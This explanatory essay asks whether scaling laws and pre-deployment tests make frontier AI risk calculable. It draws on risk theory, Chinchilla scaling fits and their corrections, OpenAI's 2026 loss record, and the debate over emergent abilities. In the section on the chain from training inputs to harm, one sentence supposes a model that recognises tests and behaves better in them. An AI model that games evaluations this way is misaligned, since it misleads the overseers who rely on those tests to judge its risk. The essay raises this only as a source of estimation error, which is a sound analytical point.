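# Whether scaling laws and pre-deployment evaluation make frontier AI risk calculable

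## What it would mean for the risk of a technology to be calculable

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Most are language models, which a small number of companies build by training them on very large amounts of text with very large amounts of computing power. Before a company releases a new model, it tries, sometimes with outside help, to assess how dangerous the model might be. Scaling laws and pre-deployment evaluations may help it do so. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's average error in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Pre-deployment evaluations are tests, run before release, of what the model can do and how it tends to act.

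The risk of a technology is calculable when someone can list its possible outcomes and give each a well-grounded probability and a severity. Most of the debate over what this requires comes from work on insurance, reactors and pesticides. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and sociologists have argued that a society adopting a new technology is experimenting on itself, because nobody can work out the dangers until people have lived with the technology for a while. Frontier AI may be an exception, because its developers can forecast at least one property of a model before training it and can examine the finished model at length before releasing it.

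### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too nearly unique. He was trying to explain why profit exists when competition ought to push prices down to costs. Risk alone could not explain it, because a loss that is predictable across a group becomes an ordinary cost. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so the customer pays for the loss as for glass or labour. Fire insurance turns losses on buildings into a similar cost by pooling many owners.

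A gambler can work out the odds of a fair die without throwing it, and an actuary can calculate the chance of a fire from past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory can do neither and has to estimate. The manufacturer may express the chance of success as 70 per cent, in the same form as an actuary's figure, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat that estimate as an objective probability because it isn't based on a count of similar cases. He made two concessions that matter for AI. He accepted that nothing is wholly unique, so the manufacturer's case differs from the actuary's only in degree. He also accepted that a person's past judgements can themselves form a group of similar cases, so other people can calculate a forecaster's error rate from a long enough record in one field.

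All of this assumes that the decision-maker knows what might happen. Knight mentioned only in passing that some events are so revolutionary that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, treated not knowing what might happen as a separate category, ignorance. A roulette player knows the possible outcomes and their odds. An explorer entering an unmapped jungle knows about tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, which is uncertainty in Knight's sense. The explorer is also ignorant of some possible outcomes, because the jungle probably holds dangerous species that nobody has described. Hansson complained that risk analysts suffer from a "tuxedo syndrome", treating the jungle as if it were the casino, and so come to believe they know how big the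 dangers are when they do not.

### What the calculation needs

In ordinary speech a risk can be an unwanted event, the cause of one, or its probability. Analysts who want one total for a whole technology use the expectation value, the sum over all scenarios of probability times severity:

R = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and xᵢ is the damage it would do. If an operation has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 per cent chance of one that kills a single person, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07.

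In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two engineers who worked on nuclear risk, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people and a one-in-ten chance of killing ten both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone regards them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore defined risk as the whole set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. One can plot the set as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Where the frequencies are uncertain, the curve becomes a family of curves, each with its own degree of confidence.

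Both versions require a complete list of outcomes, grounds for the probabilities, and a way to measure the severities.

Early on, nuclear engineers had trouble listing all the ways an accident could start. In 1975 someone looking for leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry reactor in the United States. *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994) recounts that the official Reactor Safety Study of the year before had not considered a cable fire as the start of a major accident. Later simulations that included a candle revealed deficiencies in almost every American reactor. Clifford Beck, a senior official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had recognized the general problem in a 1965 internal memorandum, which was that an analyst has to assume some set of conditions before calculating anything, and no calculation can show that it was the right set.

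A calculated probability can be far too low if it treats connected failures as independent. Suppose an accident needs two safety valves to fail in the same year, and experience shows that each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing that year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, but only if the failures are independent. Hansson points out that one careless maintenance crew or one episode of extreme heat can disable both valves, and that nobody can in practice find all such connections. The true figure might be close to 1 in 500. Severity is also hard to calculate because deaths and lost property have no natural common unit, and slow harms are even harder to measure. Krohn and Weyer observe that with a substance like the insecticide DDT, researchers could not be sure what effects to look for or for how long, because the effects arose from its interactions with a whole environment.

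### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians and decision theorists think Knight's distinction is a mistake, because they take probability to measure a degree of belief, and a person can have a degree of belief about anything, including a one-off event. In *Truth and probability* (1931), Frank Ramsey proposed measuring such beliefs by the bets a person would accept, and argued that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 60 per cent confident that an accident will happen, and also 60 per cent confident that it will not, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together pay $1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents. In *The Foundations of Statistics*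 (1954), Leonard Savage generalised the position by proving that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions will choose as if it assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility.

If that is right, nobody who decides whether to permit a technology can avoid judging its risk. Suppose the technology would bring a benefit B, and the disaster it might cause would do harm H. Permitting it makes sense only if the probability of disaster is below B/H. A regulator who permits or forbids it has therefore, in effect, judged whether the probability is below B/H, even if they say the odds are unknowable. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that a lack of data is a reason to use probability rather than to refuse it, since probability is precisely the tool for handling a lack of data.

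They applied the same idea to ignorance. Add one more line to the list of scenarios, called "other", to hold everything nobody has thought of. There is always some evidence about it, namely that nothing in the category has happened yet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

where φ is the yearly frequency of "other" accidents and E is the record so far. If such accidents would arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). After a thousand reactor-years without one, a frequency of one every ten years is out of the question, because e^(−100) is practically zero.

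The trick is useful, but how far it can shift an estimate depends entirely on T, the time in service. For a machine with one month of service, the same factor is e^(−0.1/12), or about 0.99, so a person who initially feared an accident every ten years has almost no reason to change their mind. The procedure also gives only the frequency of accidents that nobody has imagined, not their severity, so the triplet remains incomplete.

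Coherence requires one person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't require them to match the world. One analyst can put the chance of a catastrophe at one in two and another at one in a million without either accepting a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose. Ramsey himself distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic that concerns which beliefs are reasonable to hold. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, made the stronger claim that two rational people with identical information must assign identical probabilities. This principle would resolve such disagreements if there were an agreed method for turning limited information into a starting probability, but there is none for one-off events.

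The Bayesian is right that uncertainty is no excuse for refusing to give a number, since people who must decide will act on one anyway. But coherence does not make a number well grounded. A number is better grounded when it rests on counted frequencies in similar cases, a regularity that has held up outside the data used to find it, or the judgement of forecasters whose past probabilities came out about right. Where none of these is available, the number is somebody's opinion. Psychologists have found that people place too much confidence in such opinions, which is why Hansson wants experts' estimates kept clearly apart from observed frequencies.

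Another question is how to treat dangers nobody can name. Kaplan and Garrick note that the list of scenarios is incomplete for every course of action, including not building the reactor, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to choose one over another. Hansson replies, in effect, that some lists are less complete than others. Releasing a new species of earthworm that would replace the common one involves far more unknowns than leaving the common one alone. He would take unknown dangers more seriously when the options differ this much in their unknowns, when what is proposed is new, when its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system that has settled into balance. He also warns against giving unknown dangers too much weight. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert every ocean on earth. Polywater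 did not exist, but scientists would never have found that out if they had heeded the warning.

### New technology as an experiment on society

Krohn and Weyer argued that many technologies do not follow the traditional order, in which scientists make their mistakes in a laboratory, where the damage stays small, and society then applies the knowledge that survives. A theory of reactor safety, for example, is about accidents, so only accidents can properly test it, but its purpose is to prevent them. The testing therefore happens in operating plants, with the public nearby.

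One of Krohn and Weyer's cases is Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Its designers expected to face Soviet weapons, and nobody had programmed the software to identify Allied-made missiles. This came to light in 1986, when the Navy fought off Libyan forces that were using them. Two years later an Aegis ship in the Persian Gulf, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The official investigation concluded that the system had worked and the crew had erred. Krohn and Weyer object that a bad interface between crew and machine is also a human error, made by designers who had too little data on how the two behave together under realistic conditions.

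They counted a social change as an experiment only if it had hypotheses, an arrangement for testing and observing, and an organised research process. By this definition, a society that introduces a technology without watching what follows is just undergoing hazardous change.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Ibo van de Poel, 2015) gives a more exact definition. A technology is experimental if there is only limited operational experience with it, so that people cannot straightforwardly, if at all, assess its social benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental with respect to only some of its effects. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than half a century, but that is very little experience with waste that must be stored safely for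 up to 10,000 years.

Van de Poel presents this as a way of living with a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what it will do; by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. Most approaches to responsible innovation try to escape the dilemma by better anticipating a technology's effects. Van de Poel doubts that anticipation can remove surprises, and adds that it tends to draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as a "grey goo" of self-copying nanorobots that eat the planet. He would rather introduce technologies gradually, watch their effects, and correct problems as they appear. His definition also allows for assessing risk through simulations and laboratory tests, but he thinks these usually leave large unknowns. Whether they do so for frontier AI is an empirical question.

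Peter Kroes, a colleague at Delft, objected to the word "experiment" itself in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015). He argued that in a real experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system, sets the conditions, and can stop the experiment. A power grid or a transport network includes operators, customers, laws and billing offices, and the people in it act for reasons of their own. They may go on strike or redesign parts of the system, and nobody controls it from outside. Kroes also considers a looser notion, the "design experiment", in which practitioners keep adjusting the intervention as they go. But if the system keeps changing during the experiment, it becomes unclear what anyone has learned and which state of the system the lesson applies to. A company that revises an AI model every few months while millions of people use it faces the same problem.

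Krohn and Weyer had already conceded that control weakens or disappears outside the laboratory, so part of the dispute is about the word "experiment". The objection also weakens the case for calculability, because introducing a technology without controls exposes people to the same danger as an experiment would but yields less knowledge.

### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on text from the web, books and computer code, and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

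Pretraining loss is the average error that remains on text the model has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token | preceding text)

The sum runs over N tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity would be 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. Scaling laws describe this loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

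After pretraining, a model only continues text. If asked a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training shapes how the model reasons, when it refuses, and how it carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. It aims for high scores on the training tasks rather than a low pretraining loss.

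Pre-deployment evaluation uses several kinds of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics questions with known answers. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Other tests measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. The results depend a good deal on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out the model's best performance.

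### From training inputs to harm

Between the resources that go into a model and the damage it might do lies a chain:

training inputs → pretraining loss → abilities → behaviour → use → harm

A company can work out the first link by taking measurements and fitting curves to them. The next link, from loss to abilities, is harder because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous ability may depend on very little of that text. How those abilities show up in behaviour depends on post-training and the situation the model is in. Use depends on customers, criminals, competitors and governments, who respond to what the model can do and to one another. Harm also depends on defences, so the same skill at finding software flaws does more damage where nobody installs updates.

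Calculating a probability of harm requires an estimate for each of the five links, and the errors accumulate. If the result is the product of five factors, each right only to within a factor of three, it could be off by a factor of as much as 3⁵, or 243, in either direction. The errors may also share a cause, as with the two valves. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would distort the estimates of both its abilities and its behaviour. Nor can good evidence about one link replace evidence about the next, since a company might know its model's loss to three decimal places without knowing who will misuse the model.

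### The case for calculability and the case against

The best version of the thesis that frontier AI risk is calculable relies on regularities and bounds, so it does not require every number in the expectation formula. Loss falls smoothly as inputs grow, so a developer knows roughly what it is about to build. If abilities follow loss, and apparent jumps come from crude scoring, then developers will have warning before dangerous abilities arrive. The finished model is software, so testers can copy it exactly and run it a million times in conditions they choose. This answers Knight's worry about unique situations. Reactor engineers can do nothing comparable with meltdowns. Each model also resembles the one before it, so operating experience carries over, as it does from one bridge to the next.

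Most importantly, a bound on the risk can replace a complete list of possible outcomes. Physicists once feared that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would destroy the earth. Hansson reports that they dismissed the fear because particles of equal or higher energy constantly strike the planet from space, so they did not have to list the exotic states of matter an accelerator might create. Similarly, if a model cannot carry out the critical step of an attack even when skilled testers try to make it do so, the model adds little to the risk of that attack, regardless of who uses it or why.

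A serious critic of the thesis can grant that loss is predictable and that tests find real dangers, but object that these regularities concern training and testing rather than the harm that may follow. Testers look for the dangers on their list, as the Reactor Safety Study did, and its list did not include the candle that started the Browns Ferry fire. A million runs of one model form a homogeneous group, but the situations in which people will use it do not, and the risk depends on the probability of harm across those situations. Tests establish an upper bound on a model's ability only if they elicit its best performance, and later users have more time, better tools and different ideas. Experience with earlier models is also a poor guide, because companies release new models to do what the old ones could not. Physicists assessing the risk of particle colliders could point to cosmic rays,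 which had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Nothing comparable has tested how society responds to a new kind of machine labour, or to cheap expertise available to anyone who wants it.

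## How well scaling laws predict pretraining loss

The link from training inputs to pretraining loss is the best supported in the chain. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan (not the Kaplan who wrote with Garrick) and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters. Each doubling of the parameters lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the results form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The line held over many orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train a series of small, cheap models and extend the line to estimate the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once.

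Based on the same results, Jared Kaplan's group recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers also put most of their extra computing power into larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

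The recommendation turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run so that the final adjustments are small. Jared Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run and had taken some losses from partway through. A model partway through a run has not yet had those final adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to stop there. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and text.

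To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The 2020 line had also been smooth, so a smooth fit can still be wrong.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

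L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways, so even an unlimited model could not predict every word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

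Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. For Gopher the two penalties are 0.052 and 0.251, which gives 1.99, and about 83% of its avoidable loss came from having too little text.

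Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or roughly 6ND in total. With ten times Chinchilla's computing budget, split evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, falls from about 7 to about 6.5. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss down only to 1.81. Progress under the formula is predictable, but each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and reduces the loss by less.

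Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory suggests exponents of about 1/2 under idealised conditions, well above those they measured. In Knight's terms, the formula is closer to an actuary's table than to the odds of a die, because researchers found it by training models and measuring them, and it holds as far as those measurements support it.

### How far the fit reaches

The published constants were wrong, and nobody corrected them for two years. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the same formula to them and got different constants. The original team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical run. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the data points instead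 of summing them. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also made the reported confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs, when the team probably had fewer than 500.

The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to larger budgets, always split evenly between size and text.

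| Computing budget | Loss with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times larger | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times larger | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original and corrected constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions diverge at larger compute budgets. At ten times Chinchilla's budget, the gap between them is almost as large as the improvement from the extra compute. The corrected constants also leave less room for improvement, since they place Chinchilla only 0.16 above the irreducible loss, compared with 0.25 under the original constants.

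The correction supports scaling laws in one respect, because it makes the formula agree with the team's two other methods. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods gave about 20, close to the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 paper, found this recommendation robust to a range of disturbances. The recommendation depends mainly on α and β being nearly equal, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant.

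Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to smaller runs, predicted larger ones poorly, and did worse as the gap in computing power widened. *Skaling* (2026) reports comparisons in which the formula's error on the most distant extrapolations was three to seven times its error within the range of the fitted runs. In one of these comparisons, the formula accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.995). A modified formula reduced the distant error by more than four-fifths on one set of runs, which shows that part of the error comes from the choice of curve. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that their line bent slightly, so the smallest and largest models led to different projections.

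*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the form of the curve, the training set-up and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that papers often leave out details needed to check those conclusions. It offers a checklist for reporting but no procedure that guarantees a good fit.

### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

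A developer only needs to predict the loss of one planned run, which is easier than predicting it for every combination of model size and data. It can also train small models in exactly the way it intends to train the large one. The best case for calculability rests on these two advantages.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results of smaller models, where L is the loss, C is computing power, b is a negative exponent, and c is the floor on the loss. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The engineers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of its partial results. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that was not in its training data, was very close to the prediction.

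This prediction is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because it came before the result and spanned a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) list GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as frontier systems that scale predictably, and point out that predictability reduces the financial risk of a very expensive training run. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to get this forecast right, whatever they think about safety.

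OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast is one published success, and the company announced it after it knew the result. Knight would have allowed calculating developers' error rate, but that would require a list of all such forecasts, including the failures, and no developer has published one. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, so nobody outside the company can repeat the forecast.

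### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI measured every model on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss (log-perplexity) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to 47 per cent. All three losses are far below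 the floor of 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula because that floor is for a mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and code on its own is easier to predict.

Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the loss of 13 models against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

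*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models improved a great deal while loss was flat, but mostly through post-training. Pretraining loss leaves out post-training, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when Anthropic published its own loss curve in December.

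The figure of seven is uncertain, because the slope of a line fitted to a handful of models from a few months can easily change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Even the low end is the opposite of what one would expect from the scaling formula, under which the curve should flatten if the recipe stays fixed and computing power grows tenfold every few years.

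### Why the trend broke

The break could be partly an artifact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its collection of test code is small. Newer models also train on more code, so they might have improved at predicting code without improving much at predicting anything else. In addition, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. That could exaggerate the flat stretch, but a change made in 2024 could not cause a sudden fall in 2026.

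Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence on the worry about code. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text from after their training cutoffs. The three measures correlated strongly, and switching between them hardly changed his conclusions about the models' abilities. But individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely, and OpenAI used only one. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's account of METR's update. Anthropic used different text, so an oddity in OpenAI's test code could not have caused both changes.

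METR found no matching jump in two capability indices, which each combine many benchmarks into one score, though one might expect a jump if the break is real. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest an explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use the long stretches of reasoning they write before answering. Progress on the second skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely moves, and the balance between the two skills in OpenAI's models has changed over time. So the indices could have kept rising in the years when loss was flat and shown no jump when it began to fall. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its full reports.

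gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break itself has an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had a compute overhang, meaning computing power it could have used for pretraining earlier but had not. It could therefore apply the delayed research and scale up several times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certain, and faults METR for leaving it out.

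The delay would explain both the flat years and the steep months in OpenAI's curve. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's rate for the earlier period but about a quarter of its rate for the later one. METR's comparison with Anthropic also supports this explanation, since part of the difference between the companies may be that OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. But a delay at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began falling faster, if it did.

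If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall should end once it has used up the old research and spare computing power, but if research has become faster, the fall could continue, as Don't Worry About the Vase predicts. Telling now which explanation is right would require knowing how much computing power went into each model. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished it showed training computation there instead.

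### What a scaling law holds fixed

A scaling law predicts loss for a given recipe and budget. The recipe includes the model's design, the training method and the mix of text, which determine the constants in the formula. The budget determines the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D). The formula does not predict when a developer will find a better recipe or decide to spend ten times as much.

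The 2026 break is therefore not evidence that scaling laws failed. A developer with a new recipe can train a new set of small models, fit a new curve and predict the loss of the next large run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Developers may have predicted the 2026 losses quite accurately before the runs finished. METR's two lines plot loss over calendar time, which also depends on discoveries, chip purchases and managers' decisions.

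The effects of individually unpredictable discoveries do not always average out into a steady trend in loss. OpenAI's loss appeared to follow such a trend between 2022 and 2025. Extending that trend at the end of 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 over the following year, but the actual fall was several times larger.

How much warning people get depends heavily on which trend holds. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If log-perplexity falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, but at 0.022 a year it would take more than two and a half years. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but no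 scaling law gives a probability for such changes in training recipes.

The developer can make a well-grounded forecast of a model's loss once it has chosen a training recipe and a compute budget, usually some months before the model is finished. Outsiders could make the same forecast if the developer shared its plans and the results of its small training runs. For models nobody has planned yet, both must rely on judgement about how research will go.

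## Whether sudden new abilities are an artifact of measurement

Knowing a model's loss in advance helps with safety only if the loss indicates what the model will be able to do, and early results suggested that it often does not. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, while the full model scored 60 per cent. Google's program-writing models improved very little over two orders of magnitude in size, but the share of their programs that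 worked then rose from 6 to 13 per cent as the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its performance on one task jumps. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which varies much more from day to day than from one seasonal average to the next. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to those tokens rises from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, its loss on them falls by about 2.3 (ln 10), but its average loss falls by only 0.000023, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

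### What counts as an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results will miss the rise.

Experts have misjudged whether a larger model would gain an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the problem. Google's later model PaLM had the same general design, and its performance rose well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

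The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance but two models with more than twice as many parameters did not. A regulator therefore could not specify a model size below which a given ability is impossible.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained some of the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can get steadily closer to the answer without its score rising. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that even among small models with flat scores, the probability given to the right answers rose as model size increased. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.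 They also couldn't tell from the improving probabilities at what size the score would start to rise.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the suspicion into a mathematical argument. They start from a loss that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as a power law:

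L = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is

p = e^(−L)

which also rises smoothly. Now suppose an answer is k tokens long and the test counts it only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^k

Counting wrong tokens instead would give a total of about k(1 − p). The table shows both measures for a ten-token answer.

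| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 hardly changes the share of perfect answers, but a similar increase from 0.80 to 0.99 raises that share from 11 to 90 per cent. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as accuracy rises.

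Multiple-choice tests create jumps in a different way. A model usually gets the point if it gives the right option more probability than any other. On a question with two options, it scores nothing if it gives the right one a probability of 49 per cent and full marks if it gives it 51. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with scale but the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold.

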